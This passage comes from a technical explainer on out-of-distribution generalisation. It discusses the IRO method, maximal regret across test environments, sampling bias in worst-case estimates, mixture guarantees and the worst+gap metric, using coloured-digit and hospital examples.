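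Singh and colleagues considered combining risks without CVaR, by letting the operator set a weight for each environment, but they thought these weights would be hard to interpret. An operator might also put more weight on the easy environments, which amounts to seeking risk.

The predictor is one network that receives both an image and $\lambda$. Extra layers scale and shift the network's internal features by amounts that depend on $\lambda$, so the same weights produce a different classifier at each setting. Each training step works as follows:

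1. Draw several values of $\lambda$ from a distribution $Q$.
2. For each value, run the network at that setting, measure its risk in every training environment and combine the risks by CVaR.
3. Calculate the gradient of each CVaR, and adjust $Q$ to make the average gradient as short as possible.
4. Draw new values of $\lambda$ from the adjusted $Q$, and move the weights against the average gradient.

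The third step is meant to stop training from favouring one kind of operator. If $v_\lambda$ is the gradient for setting $\lambda$ and $v$ is the shortest average gradient over all possible distributions, then

$$v^\top v_\lambda \ \ge\ \lVert v\rVert^2 \quad\text{for every } \lambda.$$

So a small enough step against $v$ lowers the CVaR for every setting. When the shortest average has length zero, the method finds no direction that helps every setting, and training stops. Inf-Task instead draws $\lambda$ uniformly throughout training. Singh and colleagues object that a uniform distribution isn't neutral, because it is itself a definite belief about operators.

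The guarantee holds only approximately in practice, because the program estimates gradients from a limited number of draws and restricts $Q$ to the Beta family, while the proof requires that any two distributions can be mixed. A second theorem shows that an operator's excess risk shrinks as the number of examples and the number of sampled settings grow, provided the combined risk is a linear function of the separate risks. This condition is true of CVaR at $\lambda=0$ but not in general, since the environments that count as the worst depend on the predictor. The computation per training step also grows in proportion to the number of settings sampled.

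### Why IRO's row isn't one predictor

IRO's maximal regret is 29.7 points, the lowest of any trained method except the oracle. Its regrets at $e=0$ and $e=1$ are 4.2 and 29.7, which add up to 33.9. Inf-Task's add up to 35.7. No fixed predictor can have a sum below 50 points, so neither method's row can come from a single setting of $\lambda$. The sums for all seven fixed predictors are above this limit, between 58.8 and 77.9, as is the oracle's, at 53.

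Singh and colleagues explain that the operator can use $\lambda=0$ for environments like most of the training data and a $\lambda$ near 1 for the rest, but they don't list the $\lambda$ used for each cell. The accuracies suggest that the switch comes around $e=0.3$. At $e$ of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, IRO scores 95.8%, 87.2% and 78.8%, almost the same as ERM. If $\lambda$ had stayed at 0, accuracy would have kept falling by about 8.5 points per step, but it stays close to 70% from $e=0.3$ (68.9%) to $e=1$.

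The comparison with the fixed predictors is therefore uneven. Each fixed predictor applies one rule in all eleven environments, while IRO's operator knows enough about each environment to choose a suitable rule. A straight line through IRO's accuracies from $e=0.4$ to $e=1$, extended to $e=0$, gives an accuracy of about 69% there. If the operator used the cautious setting throughout the range from $e=0.4$ to $e=1$, that setting alone would have a maximal regret of about 31 points, close to VREx's 31.5. The $\lambda=0$ setting alone would do far worse, with a regret of about 72 points at $e=1$ if it behaved like ERM there.

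The fixed predictors look much better when an operator can also choose between them according to $e$, for example by using ERM up to $e=0.3$ and EQRM above it.

| | Average | Worst environment | Maximal regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRO with several settings | 74.7 | 68.9 | 29.7 |
| ERM and EQRM, switching after $e=0.3$ | **75.5** | **69.1** | 27.9 |
| ERM and group DRO, switching after $e=0.4$ | 74.4 | 64.5 | **24.5** |

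The first pair does better than IRO on all three scores. EQRM's row is one of the five with doubtful figures, but the rows for ERM and group DRO are not, and that pair has a maximal regret of 24.5 points, below the 25-point limit for fixed predictors. IRO is more convenient than two separate models because it offers a continuous range of settings in a single network, but the table contains no evidence that it is more accurate than a well-chosen pair.

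Switching can also make maximal regret and worst-environment accuracy rank predictors differently. Inf-Task has a lower maximal regret than IRM, 31.7 against 32.3, but its worst-environment accuracy is more than 6 points lower. Its lowest accuracy, 61.3%, is at $e=0.5$, where the reference accuracy is only 75% and the regret is 13.7 points. Unlike a fixed predictor tested at both ends, a predictor that switches can have its lowest accuracy in the middle for reasons other than sampling error.

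This task also may not be a good demonstration of an adjustable setting. The shape-only rule has an average error of 25% over the ten training environments, and no fixed predictor can do better at $e=0.277$. CVaR at a higher $\lambda$ is never lower than the average error, and for the shape-only rule it stays at 25%. With 0-1 loss, the shape-only rule is therefore best at every $\lambda$. Perfect training would give the operator 75% accuracy in all eleven environments at any setting, with a maximal regret of 25 points, which would beat IRO's reported results on all three scores. The setting made a difference only because the network relied on colour at $\lambda=0$, as ERM did.

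Singh and colleagues acknowledge that operators may find it hard to state their level of risk aversion, and that it is unclear how to match a level to a particular environment. In the digit task, the operator needs to know whether colour predicts the label as it did in most of the training data, which is most of what separates the environments.

### Regret over operators' preferences

Singh and colleagues also use the term maximum regret for something else. Their formal definition takes the largest shortfall over values of $\lambda$, not over environments. If $f_\lambda$ is the predictor an operator with preference $\lambda$ gets, and $f_\lambda^*$ is the best single predictor for that preference, the definition is

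$$\sup_{\lambda\in[0,1]}\big[\text{CVaR}_\lambda(f_\lambda) - \text{CVaR}_\lambda(f_\lambda^*)\big].$$

An ordinary method uses the same predictor $f_\lambda$ at every $\lambda$. The reference $f_\lambda^*$ must also use one rule for all environments, unlike the Bayes references in the digit table, which use a different classifier in each.

Over the eleven test environments and with 0-1 loss, the shape-only rule has the lowest possible CVaR at every $\lambda$. Its regret over preferences is therefore zero, meaning that no operator limited to one rule could do better, whatever their attitude to risk. Its maximal regret over environments is still 25 points, because in some environment a local classifier could do better by that much.

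Maximal regret over preferences would rank the fixed predictors in the digit table by worst-environment accuracy. The reference's CVaR is 25% at every $\lambda$, and a predictor's own CVaR never falls as $\lambda$ rises, so the gap between them is largest at the highest, most cautious $\lambda$. That gap equals the predictor's highest risk minus 25 points, which is 6.5 points for VREx and 46.7 for ERM. Singh and colleagues didn't report these figures. They used the formal definition in two regression experiments, where regret is a difference in loss rather than accuracy.

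The first experiment used artificial data. In each environment, the label was a slope times the input, plus noise. The slope was close to either 1 or −1, with equal probability. There were 250 training and 250 test environments, with 100 examples each. The figures are averages over five repetitions.

| Compared with fixed predictors | Maximum regret | Compared with adjustable predictors | Maximum regret |
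|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for $\lambda=0$ | 6.177 | $\lambda$ drawn from Beta(5, 5) | 1.79 |
| Trained for $\lambda=1$ | 2.010 | $\lambda$ drawn from Beta(5, 1) | 1.57 |
| Trained for $\lambda$ drawn uniformly | 1.971 | Inf-Task | 0.935 |
| IRO | **0.867** | IRO | **0.56** |

IRO has the lowest regret in both comparisons, but its regret is 0.867 in one and 0.56 in the other, a gap far larger than the reported standard errors. The settings must have differed, so the two sets of results shouldn't be combined. Inf-Task's 0.935, for example, would look like a close second if it were compared with IRO's 0.867 instead of 0.56. At high levels of risk aversion, Inf-Task and the predictor trained with Beta(5, 1) did better than IRO.

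The result for average-case training is puzzling. With squared error and slopes evenly split around zero, a predicted slope close to zero minimises both the average risk and the highest risk. Training for $\lambda=0$ and for $\lambda=1$ should therefore give almost the same predictor, yet the reported regrets are 6.177 and 2.010. An uneven split between the two groups of slopes, or a different loss, might explain the difference. As described, the experiment is weak evidence about how much worse average-case training performs for a cautious operator.

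The second experiment predicted bicycle rentals from the weather, using 17,379 observations over two years. Each season of each year was one environment. The first year's seasons were used for training and the second year's for testing. Maximum regret was 4.81 for average-case training, 0.72 for Inf-Task, 0.66 for worst-case training and 0.42 for IRO.

Most of the gain comes from training for the worst case instead of the average, which alone removes 4.15 of the 4.81. IRO removes another 0.24. That last difference is about three times its standard error, and IRO's lead over Inf-Task is about twice its standard error. The standard errors describe variation between repeated runs on the same four test seasons, so they don't show how the methods would rank in another city or year.

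At high $\lambda$, IRO did better than the supposedly ideal predictor trained for exactly that preference, so its measured regret there was negative. This is another form of the weak-reference problem described earlier. Near $\lambda=1$, CVaR counts only the worst of the four training seasons, so the specialised predictor learns from about a quarter of the data. Singh and colleagues suggest that IRO avoids this because its predictions change smoothly with $\lambda$, which lets it use information from neighbouring settings. Because the reference can be beaten, the true regrets could be higher than the reported ones for every method, including IRO.

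## What a score on tested environments says about others

In the coloured-digit study, ERM had the lowest maximal regret of the seven fixed predictors over the first six environments but the highest over all eleven. Maximal regret describes a predictor only in the tested environments, and extending it to another environment requires an assumption about how that environment relates to them.

### Adding and repeating environments

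Write $r_e(f)$ for the regret of predictor $f$ in environment $e$. If a tester adds an environment $e'$ to the test set $T$, the score becomes

$$\max\Big(\max_{e\in T} r_e(f),\ r_{e'}(f)\Big).$$

Testing a model on more environments can raise its maximal regret but can't lower it. Leaving out a hard environment can lower it, so two maximal regrets are comparable only if they were measured on the same environments.

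Maximal regret also tends to rise with the number of test environments. Hwang, Kang and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization* that the largest of $N$ error rates drawn independently from a uniform distribution between $a$ and $b$ has an expected value of $(a+bN)/(N+1)$. The same formula applies to regrets. If a predictor's regrets are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 12 points, its expected maximal regret is 8 points with two test environments, 10 with five and 11 with eleven.

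Repeating an environment changes the average but not the maximum. Suppose hospital B from the two-hospital example has two identical sites, and the tester counts each as an environment. The average accuracies of P, Q and R become 72%, 72.7% and 72%, so Q overtakes R. Their maximal regrets are still 15, 6 and 9. A tester therefore can't change the ranking by maximal regret by including near-copies of one hospital, but one unusual clinic can also influence the maximum as much as twenty typical ones.

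### Sampling error in the maximum

Noise inflates the largest of several estimates, on average. Suppose the true regret is 5 points in each of two hospitals, and each estimate is independently 4 or 6 with equal probability. The larger estimate is 6 three times out of four and 4 otherwise, so the estimated maximum averages 5.5. With ten such hospitals, the maximum is 6 unless all ten estimates are low, so it averages almost exactly 6.

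If the errors follow a normal distribution, the maximum over ten hospitals with equal true regrets is too high by about 1.5 standard errors on average. In the earlier example with 1,000 patients, the standard error was about 0.9 points, so the bias is about 1.4 points. With 100 patients per hospital, the bias would be about 4.5 points, and a predictor with a true maximal regret of 5 would typically score between 9 and 10. The bias is much smaller when one hospital's regret is far above the others'.

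Small environments cause most of the errors in identifying which environment has the highest regret. Suppose a large hospital has a true regret of 6 points, estimated with a standard error of 0.5, while a small one has a true regret of 4 points, estimated with a standard error of 4. The small hospital would appear to have the higher regret in almost a third of tests.

There is a limit to the error, though. If $\hat r_e$ is the estimated regret, then

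$$\Big|\max_e r_e - \max_e \hat r_e\Big| \ \le\ \max_e \big|r_e - \hat r_e\big|.$$

Freni and colleagues use this inequality to prove that their training method approaches the best solution as the amount of data grows. For testers, it means that if every estimated regret is within 2 points of its true value, the estimated maximum is also within 2 points of the true maximum. To give 95% confidence that the estimates for ten hospitals are all within their margins of error at once, a simple correction widens each margin from about 2 standard errors to 2.8, or from 1.8 points to 2.6 in the example with 1,000 patients.

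### How to report it

A tester should name the environment with the largest regret and give the number of scoring examples there. Resampling can then show how uncertain both the maximum and the choice of environment are:

1. In each environment, draw as many scoring examples as the original sample contains, at random and with replacement. Keep the results of the predictor and the reference together for each example.
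2. Recalculate every regret and take the largest.
3. Repeat this about 1,000 times, recording the maximum and the environment where it occurs.

The middle 95% of the resampled maxima gives a rough confidence interval, but this interval tends to be too high because resampling adds noise to estimates that are already noisy. The tester can measure how far the average resampled maximum lies above the original estimate and shift the interval down to correct for it.

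The tester can also choose the worst environment using half the scoring data and estimate its regret from the other half. This estimate is unbiased for the chosen environment, whose true regret can't exceed the true maximum. It therefore underestimates the true maximum on average, if anything, while the ordinary maximum overestimates it. Neither method corrects for a weak reference or the luck of a single training run, so the tester should also retrain both models several times.

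The full regret profile lists the regret in every environment, which gives information that an interval for the maximum does not. Regrets of 1, 1, 1 and 9 points have the same maximum as regrets of 8, 9, 9 and 9, but the two cases need different fixes. In the first case, the developer should look for something unusual about the environment with a regret of 9 points.

### Mixtures of the tested environments

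Freni and colleagues prove that maximal regret covers some environments that nobody has tested. Take environments $e_1,\dots,e_K$ and weights $q_1,\dots,q_K$ that are at least zero and add up to 1. The mixture $P_q$ is the distribution obtained by choosing environment $e_k$ with probability $q_k$ and drawing an example from it. If the reference is the best predictor in the model class, then

$$\max_q\, r_{P_q}(f) = \max_k\, r_{e_k}(f).$$

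The largest regret over all mixtures is thus the same as the largest regret over the environments themselves. Freni and colleagues state this for training environments and squared error, but the proof also works for test environments and for 0-1 loss:

1. The risk of $f$ in a mixture is the weighted average of its risks in the separate environments.
2. The best attainable risk in the mixture is at least the weighted average of the best attainable risks. The mixture has to use one reference for all its examples, while the separate environments can each have their own.
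3. Subtracting gives
$$r_{P_q}(f)\ \le\ \sum_k q_k\, r_{e_k}(f)\ \le\ \max_k\, r_{e_k}(f).$$
4. Each environment is itself a mixture, with all the weight on one component, so some mixture reaches the maximum.

Suppose a new clinic draws 30% of its patients from the population of hospital A and 70% from that of hospital B. Predictor Q has an accuracy of 71.8% there, and the best attainable accuracy is at most 77.5%, so Q's regret is at most 5.7 points and could be much lower. In the coloured-digit model, the shape-only rule has a regret of 25 points at both $e=0$ and $e=1$, but zero regret at $e=0.5$, which is an equal mixture of those two environments.

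The theorem also implies that testing each ward of a hospital separately can raise the maximal regret but never lower it, because a hospital is a mixture of its wards. A predictor with a maximal regret of 6 points over hospitals could have a regret of 20 points in one ward.

### Mixtures of regression functions

For numerical labels, Freni and colleagues give a second result, which covers environments that aren't mixtures of the tested data. Let $f^e(x)$ be the average label for input $x$ in environment $e$, known as the regression function. The new environment's regression function must be a weighted average of the tested ones,

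$$f^{\text{new}}(x) = \sum_k q_k\, f^{e_k}(x),$$

with the same weights for every $x$. Suppose the label is always 1 in one tested environment and always −1 in another. An equal mixture of the data contains both labels, half of each. An environment where the label is always 0 has the same regression function as that mixture, but no mixture of the tested data could produce it.

The result says that no predictor has a higher regret in such a new environment than its maximal regret over the tested ones. It requires two assumptions. The inputs must have the same distribution in every environment, and the model class must contain all weighted averages of the tested regression functions. The regret is then

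$$r_{\text{new}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_k q_k f^{e_k}(X) - f(X)\Big)^2\Big].$$

This is a convex function of the weights, so it is largest when all the weight is on one tested environment. It doesn't depend on the noise variance, so the new environment can be noisier than any tested one. Earlier work formally stated the result only for the improvement over a null model.

For squared error itself, the result also requires the noise variance to be equal in every environment. Suppose two tested environments have noise variances of 1 and 4, and the predictor's mean squared distance from the regression function is 0.5 in both. Its highest risk in the tests is 4.5. In a new environment with the second regression function but a noise variance of 9, its risk is 9.5, more than double that maximum, while its regret is still 0.5. This is an advantage of regret for anyone who expects noise to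 vary.

The assumption about inputs is harder to satisfy. Suppose a predictor is exact for common patients but off by 10 units for a rare type that makes up 1% of patients in every tested hospital. Its regret is $0.01\times 10^2 = 1$. In a new hospital where half the patients are of the rare type, its regret is 50, even if the regression function is the same.

The second result adds nothing when labels are only 0 or 1. The average label for an input is then the probability of a 1, which fixes the distribution of labels for that input. With the same inputs in every environment, any environment the second result covers is already a mixture of the tested data.

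### Where the guarantees end

In the coloured-digit model, the probability of each combination of shape, colour and label is linear in $e$. Any mixture of the environments $e=0.1$ and $e=0.2$ is therefore an environment with $e$ between those values. The colour-only rule has no regret at either end, so the theorem implies that it has none in between. At $e=0.9$, which is outside this range, its regret is 80 points.

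Adjusting the level of caution, as the IRO method of Singh and colleagues allows, probably wouldn't prevent this failure if a developer had only $e=0.1$ and $e=0.2$ for training. The colour-only rule has a lower risk than the shape-only rule in both environments, so any weighting of the two risks favours colour.

A penalty for differences in risk between the training environments, as in VREx, can help here. The straight lines from earlier explain why. For a fixed predictor,

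$$R_{0.9} = R_{0.2} + 7\,(R_{0.2} - R_{0.1}).$$

Each percentage point of difference between the two training risks adds seven points to the risk at $e=0.9$. For the colour-only rule this gives $20+70=90\%$, and for a rule with equal training risks it adds nothing. The penalty relies on risk continuing to change at the same rate far beyond the tested range, an assumption the mixture theorem doesn't make. This holds by design for coloured digits but may not hold for real hospitals.

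Predictors can still do well in environments outside the mixtures, although nothing guarantees it. Freni and colleagues trained random forests on 20 Californian counties to minimise the highest risk. The forests had the lowest worst-case error of five methods in four of the five groups of held-out counties.

### Worst error plus gap

Other summaries of the same test results rest on different assumptions about unseen environments. Hwang and colleagues discuss three coloured-digit environments where colour gives the right label 90%, 85% and 80% of the time ($e$ of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 in the notation used here). The table compares the colour-only and shape-only rules on several summaries, in percentage points. Lower is better in every row.

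| | Colour-only | Shape-only |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | **15** | 25 |
| Highest error | **20** | 25 |
| Maximal regret | **0** | 15 |
| Worst+gap | 30 | **25** |
| Highest minus lowest error | 10 | **0** |
| Highest minus lowest regret | **0** | 10 |
| Error in an unseen environment, $e=0.9$ | 90 | **25** |

Worst+gap is the measure that Hwang and colleagues propose. With $N$ environments, each held out in turn, it is

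$$\text{worst error} + \frac{\text{worst error} - \text{best error}}{N-2}.$$

It needs at least three environments. The added term is meant to estimate how much higher the error could be in untested environments.

Hwang and colleagues support the formula with two theorems. In one, they assume that the errors are independent draws from a uniform distribution and conclude that the highest possible error is about $(N+1)/N$ times the worst tested error. With four environments, this gives 31% for a predictor whose error is 25% everywhere, which can't be right. Their proof drops a term that is small only when errors vary enough. A direct calculation under the same assumption gives a formula like worst+gap, but with $N-1$ instead of $N-2$.

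The other theorem leads to the formula as an upper limit on the error of a fixed predictor. It assumes that the worst tested error lies in the top $1/N$ of the full range of errors and the best in the bottom $1/N$. With four environments, the tested errors must reach the top and bottom quarters of the range. The colour-only rule breaks this assumption because its errors range from 0 to 100% over all values of $e$ but only from 10% to 20% in the tests.

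Worst+gap still selects the right rule in the table, but only because there are so few environments. With five environments spread evenly over the same range, the colour-only rule would score $20+10/3=23.3$ and be selected. Using the formula means treating the extra tests as evidence that little lies outside the tested range, even though they all lie between the same two values.

Hwang and colleagues compared each measure with the highest error over a much larger set of environments, for the 14 algorithms in DomainBed. For coloured digits, the larger set had 101 environments, with $e$ from 0 to 1. The algorithms were given between 4 and 24 of these. Colour was correlated with the label in one direction in most of them and in the opposite direction in a few. The table gives the average Spearman correlation with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation.

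| | Worst error only | Gap only | Worst+gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | **0.749** | 0.694 | 0.720 |
| Coloured cats and dogs | 0.556 | **0.662** | 0.641 |
| Photographs with a coloured line | 0.454 | 0.460 | **0.632** |

On the digits, worst+gap correlated better with the truth than average error did in all twelve configurations, by 0.35 on average. In one configuration the correlation for average error was −0.46, so algorithms with better averages tended to do worse in the full set. But the worst error alone did slightly better than worst+gap, so most of the improvement on digits seems to have come from considering the worst environment. Adding the gap made a clear difference only on the photographs with a coloured line.

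Hwang and colleagues also count how often each measure selected the truly best algorithm on the digits. Worst+gap did so in 25 of 36 runs and average error in 9. But the best algorithm was group DRO in 28 runs and VREx in the rest, so always choosing group DRO would have beaten worst+gap on this count.

The evidence from more ordinary images is weaker. Hwang and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption, like those a poor camera might produce, to the four environments in each of PACS and VLCS, which gave 64 environments per dataset. Worst+gap had the higher correlation in all twelve runs of the main comparison, but by only 0.06 on average.

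These experiments judge every measure by the highest error rather than by maximal regret. The choice makes no difference for fixed predictors on the digits, because the full set includes both $e=0$ and $e=1$, where the two criteria give the same ranking. The results may not carry over to data where the best attainable accuracy varies more irregularly.

### Quantiles over environments

Eastwood and colleagues' quantile approach treats environments as random draws from one distribution. A tester could apply it to regret and report the level that 90% of environments stay below. This level doesn't measure how much higher regret could be in the other 10%.

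If a predictor is fixed before testing, and its regrets in $N$ tested environments and a new one are independent draws from the same distribution, each of the $N+1$ regrets is equally likely to be the largest. The chance that regret in the new environment exceeds the maximal regret in the tested ones is therefore $1/(N+1)$, ignoring ties and sampling error. This is 20% after four tests and about 9% after ten.

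To be 95% confident that at least 90% of all environments have regret below the tested maximum, a tester needs 29 environments, since $0.9^{29}$ is the first power of 0.9 below 0.05. The four environments of PACS or VLCS are far too few. The calculation also assumes that the tested environments are an independent random sample of all environments. This can fail however many are tested, for instance if only well-equipped hospitals share their data and the predictor is meant for poorly equipped ones.

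### Equal regrets and transferability

Work on transferability asks whether a predictor that is close to the best in one environment is also close to the best in another. One way to measure this is the difference between the largest and smallest regret,

$$\max_e r_e(f) - \min_e r_e(f).$$

A small difference between a predictor's regrets in the tested environments is reassuring about a new environment only if whatever kept those regrets similar also holds there. A small difference also doesn't make the predictor good, since a regret of 30 points in every environment gives a difference of zero, so a tester has to look at the size of the regrets as well.

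Comparing regrets instead of errors helps when some environments are harder than others. In the two-hospital example, a predictor with the best attainable accuracy in both hospitals would have errors of 5% and 30%, but zero regret in each. A penalty on unequal errors would count the 25-point difference against it, and could push training towards a predictor that is needlessly bad in hospital A.

With coloured digits, the same subtraction hides a sign that colour is unreliable. The colour-only rule's error rises from 10% to 20% over the three environments in the first table, but the Bayes classifier also relies on colour there, so its error rises by the same amount and the regrets stay at zero. Measured against an invariant oracle with 75% accuracy in every environment, the colour-only rule would have regrets of −15, −10 and −5 points, which would show the 10-point rise again. But the tester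 must already know that shape is the stable feature to use that oracle as the reference.
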